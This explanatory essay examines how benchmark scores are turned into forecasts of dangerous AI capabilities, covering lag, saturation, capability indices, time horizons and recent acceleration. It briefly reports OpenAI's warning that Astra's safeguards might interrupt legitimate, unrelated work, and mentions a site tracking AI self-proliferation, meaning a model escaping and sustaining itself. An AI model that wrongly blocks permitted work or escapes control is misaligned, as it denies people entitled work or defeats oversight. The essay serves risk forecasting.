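# Do academic AI benchmarks distort forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

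## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be wrong

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities estimate when an AI model will be able to do serious harm or help a person do it. Developers, governments and outside research groups make these forecasts, and many start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The most familiar benchmarks are academic and text-based, made up of written questions or coding problems whose answers can be checked. Their scores are easy to collect and go back years, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a given score. People disagree about whether that date helps predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

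### Test scores and thresholds

The following invented question resembles those in a benchmark exam. A flask holds acetic acid and sodium acetate in equal concentrations, and the acid's pKa, a measure of its strength, is 4.8. A chemist dilutes the solution tenfold with water. Is the pH now 3.8, 4.8, 5.8 or 7.0? The answer is 4.8, because the pH depends on the ratio of the two substances, which dilution does not change. A real benchmark has many such questions, often much harder, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research published before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Benchmarks with scores this high are close to saturation,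 the point at which leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

In another invented example, a coding task, a user complains that a calendar program crashes whenever someone adds one month to January 31. The model receives the complaint and the program's code, and edits the code. A script then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the model scores a point if they all pass. This is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can quickly and automatically check whether the model succeeded. If the model has to search through files, run the program, read the error messages and try again, it is acting as an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools, such as a computer terminal, to work through many steps without a person directing each one.

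Dangerous capabilities are skills that would let an AI system, or a person using one, cause severe harm. Developers and regulators set capability thresholds, which are levels at which they have said extra safeguards are due. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet reported or fixed) of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had already reached this threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had, the first of the company's models to do so.

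That definition doesn't include a test score. A forecaster using benchmarks has to choose which score on which test will represent "many well-defended critical systems", and the forecast can be no better than that choice. Construct validity is testing specialists' term for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. It can fail in mundane ways. For instance, models sometimes reach the right option on multiple-choice tests by a shortcut, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and their scores then overstate how much reasoning they did.

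### Why anyone needs a date

Safeguards take time to build, and a model may cross a capability threshold before they are ready. A company therefore has to start work on them before the test results come in. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

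Preparing years ahead of need has drawbacks, as preparing late does, and OpenAI's Astra model gives some idea of them. OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later the company was rewriting its safety framework, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. (The breach in the title did not involve Astra.) OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even in tasks unrelated to security, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

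Most leading developers now have a document like OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends a chain of if-then rules. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. It also recommends a safety margin in the thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The frameworks were much looser than this, with a median score of 18%. All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. This also limits forecasting, because nobody can say exactly when a model will cross a vaguely defined threshold.

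Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, meaning as much progress in one year as two years would bring without much AI help, where automated research is a plausible cause. Since a forecast is enough, the company can reach the threshold before any model has shown the full acceleration in a test.

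Some laws now rely on these documents too. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to supply such a framework, while California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also builds on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Governments sometimes intervene in a model's release as well. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for tests of its capabilities. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence as one of ten gaps to fill.

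Bengio and colleagues write that release decisions rest partly on tests. They report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because testing could not rule out a dangerous capability, which is a weaker finding than observing one. They also describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon or leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

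### Mis-timing and lag

Mis-timing is the gap between the date a forecast gives for a capability and the date the capability arrives. A forecast is early if its date is before the arrival and late if its date is after. A late forecast leaves people unprepared because the capability arrives sooner than they expected.

Forecasts can be mistimed because of lag, the time between a model reaching a level on a benchmark and a model reaching the matching level of the real skill. Lag is negative if the skill comes first. Lag alone does not make a forecast wrong. Suppose that AI models climb one level a year on some test, and that each level corresponds to a level of a real skill, such as breaking into company networks. The table gives two possible histories of that skill.

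| Level | Reached on the test | Reached in the real skill, if the lag is steady | Reached in the real skill, if the lag shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January, year 1 | January, year 3 (24 months) | January, year 3 (24 months) |
| 2 | January, year 2 | January, year 4 (24 months) | July, year 3 (18 months) |
| 3 | January, year 3 | January, year 5 (24 months) | January, year 4 (12 months) |
| 4 | January, year 4 | January, year 6 (24 months) | July, year 4 (6 months) |

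In March of year 3, a forecaster wants to predict when models will reach level 4 of the real skill. On trend, models will reach level 4 of the test in January of year 4. The only recorded lag between test and skill is 24 months, so the forecaster predicts January of year 6. If the lag stays the same, that forecast is exactly right, even though the test runs two years ahead of the skill. If the lag shrinks to 6 months, models reach level 4 of the skill in July of year 4, and the forecast is 18 months late. The data available in March of year 3 can't distinguish these two cases. A colleague who doesn't know about the lag and treats the test date as the skill date predicts January of year 4, which is 24 months early if the lag is steady and 6 months early if it shrinks.

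If models reach the test level at time T and the skill follows after a lag L, the skill arrives at T + L. A forecaster who estimates these as T′ and L′ is off by (T′ − T) + (L′ − L), and the forecast date is too late if this total is positive and too early if it is negative. Better statistics on the benchmark improve T′ but not L′. The two errors can cancel, so a correct forecast does not prove that the method was sound.

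One reason a lag can change is that progress speeds up. In the steady history, the real skill trails the test by two levels, which takes two years at one level a year. If models start to gain two levels a year and the gap stays at two levels, the lag falls to one year. A forecaster who still assumes a lag of two years will predict the real skill a year too late, just when capabilities are arriving faster.

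### Early, late or near enough

People who work on AI testing disagree about the size of L, its sign and whether it is constant. A common complaint is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in practice, because the tests leave out many of the complications of real work. If so, a forecaster who treats benchmark scores as a direct measure of real-world skill will predict capabilities too early.

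Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI, worry about the opposite error, missing a dangerous capability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that a test can show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. A dangerous skill might also appear without a weaker version first, and forecasters who waited for benchmarks to detect it would be late.

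The more relaxed view is that most abilities rise together, so benchmarks are a good enough gauge of all of them. A capability index naturally suggests this view because it gives each model a single number, estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. According to Bengio and colleagues, many developers and investors act on a similar view when they plan spending around scaling laws, the fairly regular gains across diverse tasks that come with more computing power.

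These views are partly compatible. The survey that describes the evaluation gap also records abilities that improved suddenly and without warning, such as adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. And an average across many tasks can follow a regular trend even when one skill is two years behind it and another is ahead. It therefore makes sense to test the views one skill at a time, on long autonomous work, cyberattack, physical work and persuasion.

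### Where exam scores and real skills might part

In long autonomous work, a mistake stays in the job until someone or something corrects it, whereas a mistake on one exam question doesn't carry over to the next. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. That improvement would barely change an exam score, so exam scores could overstate an agent's ability to complete long tasks for years and then fail to show when it suddenly improves. Bengio and colleagues cite agents that failed an entire task because of a pop-up advertisement on a website. They also give time horizons for software work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent completes with a stated probability. In 2025 it was just over two hours at 50%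 and 25 minutes at 80%, with a doubling time of about seven months.

Forecasts of cyberattack capability might instead be too late. Success is often verifiable, which suits AI training, and an attacker can usually fail many times and try again. Results also depend heavily on the tools around the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then supplied better tools and instructions, and the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 5% would have predicted a much later date for a capability that an existing model already had.

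Physical work requires skills that written exams don't test, such as grip, balance and reacting to spills. The robots that Bengio and colleagues describe could follow an order to clean an unfamiliar kitchen in controlled conditions, but coped badly with oddly shaped objects and surprises. An AI model can also contribute to physical harm by helping a person. The relevant measure is then uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they have. Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is an uplift threshold, because it depends on whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical training. A model could answer every question about a laboratory procedure and still provide little uplift if a novice's difficulty is in carrying it out.

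Persuasion can't be graded against an answer key, because the result is a change in what somebody else believes or does. A model's effect on people can shift while its exam scores stay flat. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or agreeing with users' false beliefs, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Changing someone's mind also may not require graduate-level knowledge. It may depend mostly on fluency and patience, in which case models could become persuasive well before their exam scores look alarming.

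## How benchmark scores are turned into dates, and how well they predict other skills

### From scores to a date

A forecaster turns benchmark scores into a date by fitting a curve to past models' scores and release dates, extending it, and finding when it crosses a chosen threshold. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the curve and the threshold is hard.

TakeoverBench, a public website, projects benchmark scores forward for nine dangers, using one benchmark for each. It uses CyBench for cyberattack, the Virology Capability Test for biological weapons, and ForecastBench, a test of predicting events, for political strategy. The site fits its curves to record scores, meaning the best that any model had achieved at the time. If a test has a maximum score, the site fits an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again near the maximum. Otherwise, it fits an exponential curve.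 Each projection starts from the latest record, so one unusually strong or weak model can shift every later date.

By the site's count, its tests for chemical weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation (an AI model escaping and sustaining itself) had each gone 13 months without an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash held the records on these tests, but both date from early 2025 and many models have since overtaken them. For these three dangers, the curve is therefore a guess at how newer models would score.

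The visitor has to choose which score to forecast a date for. The record on the Virology Capability Test was 48%, by Claude Opus 4.5, and the forecast date depends on whether the visitor picks 60% or 95%. Nobody has established which score, if any, corresponds to real help in making a weapon.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark gives a forecaster only a short stretch of useful data, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one capability index. They worked at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. Their equation for the score of one model on one benchmark is

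score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise steeply as C passes D. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

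The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced all 1,324 scores from 179 models. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Adding 1 to every C and every D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

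Suppose a benchmark has α = 4 and D = 2.5, and the best model's capability rises by 0.55 a year from 1.40.

| Year | Capability C | α(C − D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | −4.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.95 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.2 | 90% |

A forecaster in year 1 has seen the score rise by 9 points. On a straight line, the remaining 40 points to 50% would take about four and a half years. They take one year, so the forecast is three and a half years too late. Near the top of the curve, the same method gives a date that is too early. A line through 50% and 90% reaches 99% about three months after 90%, but the score takes just over a year to get there.

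Fitting an S-curve avoids this error, but the fit is unreliable when scores are very low. If the test has 100 questions and the year-0 model answers one correctly, an S-curve through 1% and 10% reaches 50% about 11 months after the 10% score. If a lucky guess had given the year-0 model two correct answers, the forecast would be nearly 16 months. The forecaster also has to know the scores at which the curve levels off at the bottom and top. Guessing alone scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key lower the ceiling below 100%.

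The combined index has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. Overestimating difficulty makes forecast dates too late. If D is 0.3 units too high and models gain 0.55 units a year, the forecast date for a 50% score is off by six or seven months.

### How well scores predict time horizons

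Benchmark scores help forecast dangerous capabilities only if they predict more than performance on the benchmarks themselves. Ho and colleagues tested this with time horizons, which are measured by giving AI agents tasks that human experts have been timed on. They used about 60% of the models to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then used that line to predict the time horizons of the rest.

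The researchers judged the predictions by R², the fraction by which using the scores reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for every model. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average, which can happen when researchers test a line on models they did not use to fit it.

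The combined index had an R² of 0.85 when compared with the time-horizon data, and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, had an R² of 0.75. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared too few models with that data for a comparison. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. Oddly, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, had a negative R², even though the time horizons also come largely from software work.

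Small samples may explain much of why six single benchmarks beat the combined index. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both measurements. Each of the six benchmarks shared at most 13 models with the time-horizon data, and the index shared only about twice that many, which leaves roughly ten for the test. The 0.85 is good evidence that the relationship is strong, but its exact strength is uncertain.

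An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, so a typical prediction error is √0.15, or about 39%, of the usual spread between models. Suppose the time horizons in a sample typically differ from the average by a factor of four (two doublings). A typical error is then about 0.8 of a doubling. According to the paper's conversion formula, time horizons double about every four months, so that error equals roughly three months of progress. If this scatter were the only problem, benchmarks would predict the dates of software time horizons quite well.

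### What one number leaves out

Most of the abilities these benchmarks measure rise together, which is the assumption behind a single index. When Ho and colleagues used their index to predict individual scores, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They built the index without assuming how capability changes over time or with computing power, so the steady rise of 0.55 units a year comes from the data.

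The prediction errors follow a pattern. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The paper cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. One was general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

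That second component matters for dangerous capabilities because cyberattacks and long autonomous tasks depend heavily on code, while physical tasks depend on vision. If a developer concentrates on code, its models may become good at hacking sooner than a forecast based on their overall index would predict. For robots, such a forecast would more likely be too early.

The index barely measures persuasion or laboratory work. Ho and colleagues think their set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. One factor can explain nearly all the variation in scores within such a set without predicting skills outside it.

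*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that scores on benchmarks meant to measure safety also often rise with general capability. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety, which critics call "safetywashing". For forecasters, this means that a benchmark named after a danger may mostly measure the same general capability as an exam.

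Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless propose using benchmarks to forecast harm. They would run experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI, and calculate uplift as the ratio of the two results. They would then use a statistical formula to link uplift to the models' scores on several public benchmarks. Researchers could quickly estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and would repeat the slow human trial only as a spot check or if the estimate crossed a set limit.

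The difficulty is a shortage of data. The same paper finds that existing uplift studies have too few participants, often lack control groups and use methods too different to compare. Fitting a formula with five benchmarks would require many more than five good trials, covering models of very different ability. The trials would also use harmless substitute tasks, because nobody can ethically run a trial of actual weapon-making. For those, the authors suggest as an example that predictions should achieve an R² above 0.25 on similar tasks, though an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.

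### Turning a shortfall into a delay

Even a strong correlation between benchmark scores and time horizons across models does not determine when a capability will arrive, partly because both rise over time, as do many other things. The number of people who use AI would also correlate with time horizons, but adding users would not make any model better at long tasks.

The other reason is that a constant gap doesn't change a correlation. Suppose agents' time horizons were ten times shorter on messy real work than on test tasks. Every point on the chart would move down by the same distance and R² would still be 0.85, but every forecast date would be later, by an amount that depends on how fast time horizons double.

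Let H be the time horizon on test tasks today and T its doubling time. After t months the time horizon is H × 2^(t/T). Suppose the time horizon for the real skill is k times shorter and doubles equally fast, so that it is (H/k) × 2^(t/T). It reaches H when 2^(t/T) equals k. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

lag = T × log₂(k)

| How many times shorter (k) | Lag if T is 7 months | Lag if T is 4 months |
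|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months |

In the 2025 figures for software work, the time horizon at 50% reliability was about five times the one at 80%. With that period's doubling time of seven months, models reach a given time horizon at 80% reliability about 16 months after they reach it at 50%.

If performance keeps doubling at a steady rate, an agent that is ten times worse on real work than on a test will reach its test level on real work in one or two years. A forecast that ignores this gap will be too early by that amount. People who discover the gap may conclude that the real skill is much further away, but a forecast of a decade would be wrong by many more years.

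The formula works only if both time horizons double at the same rate. If the test horizon doubles every four months and the real one every eight, the lag grows with each level. The formula also requires a starting time horizon to double, even if it is only two minutes. A robot that cannot grip the equipment at all has no time horizon for the task, so no value of k describes its shortfall.

The table also shows how far off a forecast can be when progress speeds up. If T falls from seven months to four, a forecaster who still uses the old lag for a tenfold gap will predict a date ten months too late.

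### When the trend bends

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' index, called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It puts many benchmarks on a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training improved by only 6 points a year.

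That bend would have badly misled a forecaster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130 points. At 6 points a year, the first model to reach 160 would have arrived in June 2029. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, more than three years earlier.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. Their algorithm placed the acceleration in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Gaining one unit takes almost three years at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one. A modest error in next year's predicted score can therefore become a large error in the predicted date of a distant threshold.

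Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether a forecaster could notice such a bend in time to correct for it. With realistic noise, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several types of curve predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. More recently, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gave Epoch's estimate of the trend for the most capable models as 16.6 points a year.

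METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated a further speed-up at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

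The result depends on how METR analysed the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's new trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The table applies each of METR's estimates to that earlier rate to show how long models would take to gain 29 points.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Time to gain 29 points |
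|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 23 months |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 21 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 16 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 12 months |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 8 months |

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay found that METR's data also fit a sudden jump with the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A forecaster who mistakes a one-time jump from a larger model for a lasting increase in slope will predict dates that are too early.

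The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend could keep steepening, and any straight-line extrapolation would then give dates that are too late.

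Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large that help would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods need both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor must become about four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the previous figure. Because the easy discoveries run out sooner, Cotra puts the present figure at around ten, with much uncertainty. Anthropic staff reported about twelve.

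Cotra argues that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This argument rests on several rough assumptions, which a self-reported productivity gain only weakly supports.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, ongoing). The acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models did not accelerate similarly until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may have been late to get the full benefit of reasoning training. The industry-wide trend is consistent with this, because 16.6 points a year is less than a fifth above 14, far from a second doubling. METR had seen evidence that could count against this explanation, but Anthropic removed a majority of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The public data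 are not enough to tell whether Anthropic's acceleration will continue.

### A second measure with a sharper bend

OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that pretraining loss is the key to following AI progress. The post included the company's own record.

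In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used these figures to calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They had data for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 33 months at the old rate and under five months at the new one, which moves the forecast date forward by more than two years.

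But the capability trend has not changed in the same way. In Epoch AI's figures, the top score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the existing trend. METR's own index, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has no matching break either, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

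Loss also failed to reflect an earlier period of rapid progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over that time the models' score on the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

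Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to measure how much of the improvement in benchmark scores loss does not explain. Loss and release date together predicted a model's score on the Epoch index with an R² of 0.90. But among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models were improving. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed about half of the improvement and predicted dates that were too late.

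The bend may also be temporary. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up, and a forecaster who extends it will predict dates that are too early. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Using code as the test text could distort the curve, since developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. Ivanov also tried web text and other material, and the choice made little difference for the 19 open models.

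### Are the units real?

Some critics object to forecasting dates from benchmark scores because a one-point gain doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In the worked example, capability rose by the same amount every year, but the score rose by 9 points, then 40, then 40. Someone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that progress had accelerated.

Moving to an index removes that distortion but adds a choice of scale. If a researcher squared every capability value, the models would keep the same order, but a straight trend would curve upwards. Both versions could reproduce the original scores equally well if the equation were changed to match, so nobody can show that going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. The index also depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves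 would double its weight, even though the models had not changed. Benchmark developers also aim new tests at whatever current models find hard, so the difficulty of the tests depends partly on the models' progress.

Time horizons have more natural units than the index, because an hour of work means the same thing in every year. Forecasters still usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, which treats an increase from one minute to two minutes as equal to an increase from one month to two months. The index and time horizons both show an acceleration in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if both depend on similar tasks.

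The objection does not affect comparisons of when models reached the same score. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026, almost exactly what GPT-5.5 Pro had scored three months earlier, and stretching the scale would not change that three-month gap. A straight-line forecast can also be useful without meaningful units, as long as the trend stays straight. The past decade of computing does not guarantee that it will, and the Epoch index's trend changed slope within about two years of GPT-4.

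The objection is most serious for thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. The same is true of scores on an index. Nobody knew where OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack fell on any of these scales before a model crossed it.

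## What academic benchmarks cover, and how quickly they were exhausted

### Seven benchmarks from release to saturation

Forecasters can extend a benchmark's trend only while models still get a substantial share of its questions wrong. For most well-known academic benchmarks, that period lasted one to four years. The table gives the history of seven of them. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions by specialists in many subjects. Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Safety because MMLU and GPQA no longer showed progress clearly. OSWorld gives agents tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as spreadsheets and email. The table covers only Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the research-level problems.

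| Benchmark | Released | Early top score | Human level | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 90% (experts, estimated) | Above 90%, 2024 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 90% (olympiad gold medallist) | 95%, September 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 70% (experts) | 96%, September 2026 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 72% | 85%, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 100% (people fixed every bug) | 97%, September 2026 |
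| HLE | January 2025 | 8% | 90% (experts in their own fields) | 74%, November 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 13% | No figure | 100%, September 2026 |

MMLU lasted longest. Models first scored above 90% on it in 2024, about four years after its release, according to the history of reasoning tests in Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Tier 4 of FrontierMath lasted little more than a year, although its problems can take experts weeks. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gave the record as 13%, set by GPT-5 Pro. By late September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% in a run by Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

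On OSWorld, the first agents completed 12% of tasks and people completed 72%, according to systems-analysis.ru. Anthropic reports a score of 85% for Claude Fable 5, a figure CodingFleet repeats. That score is for a revised version of the test, in which XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems.

HLE is the only one of the seven on which experts still have a clear lead. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best model scored 8.3% at the exam's launch and that the record was 48.4% in February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% with tools in November.

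At the same rate of progress, models exhaust a test sooner if its questions are all about equally hard (a large α in the score equation), so shorter lifespans don't necessarily mean faster progress.

### What saturation does to a forecast

On a saturated test, a large improvement can look like almost none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%, a difference of three questions out of 198. On Terminal-Bench Science, which gives agents scientific research tasks, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. A forecaster who followed only GPQA Diamond would have thought that AI progress in science had nearly stopped, and set later dates than the evidence justified.

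Eventually, testers stop running a benchmark and its series of scores ends. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. A harder test usually takes over, but its scores don't continue the old series. When attention moved to SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23% on it, compared with above 70% on the old test, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 80% on Pro, so after nine months the replacement was also running out of room to measure improvement.

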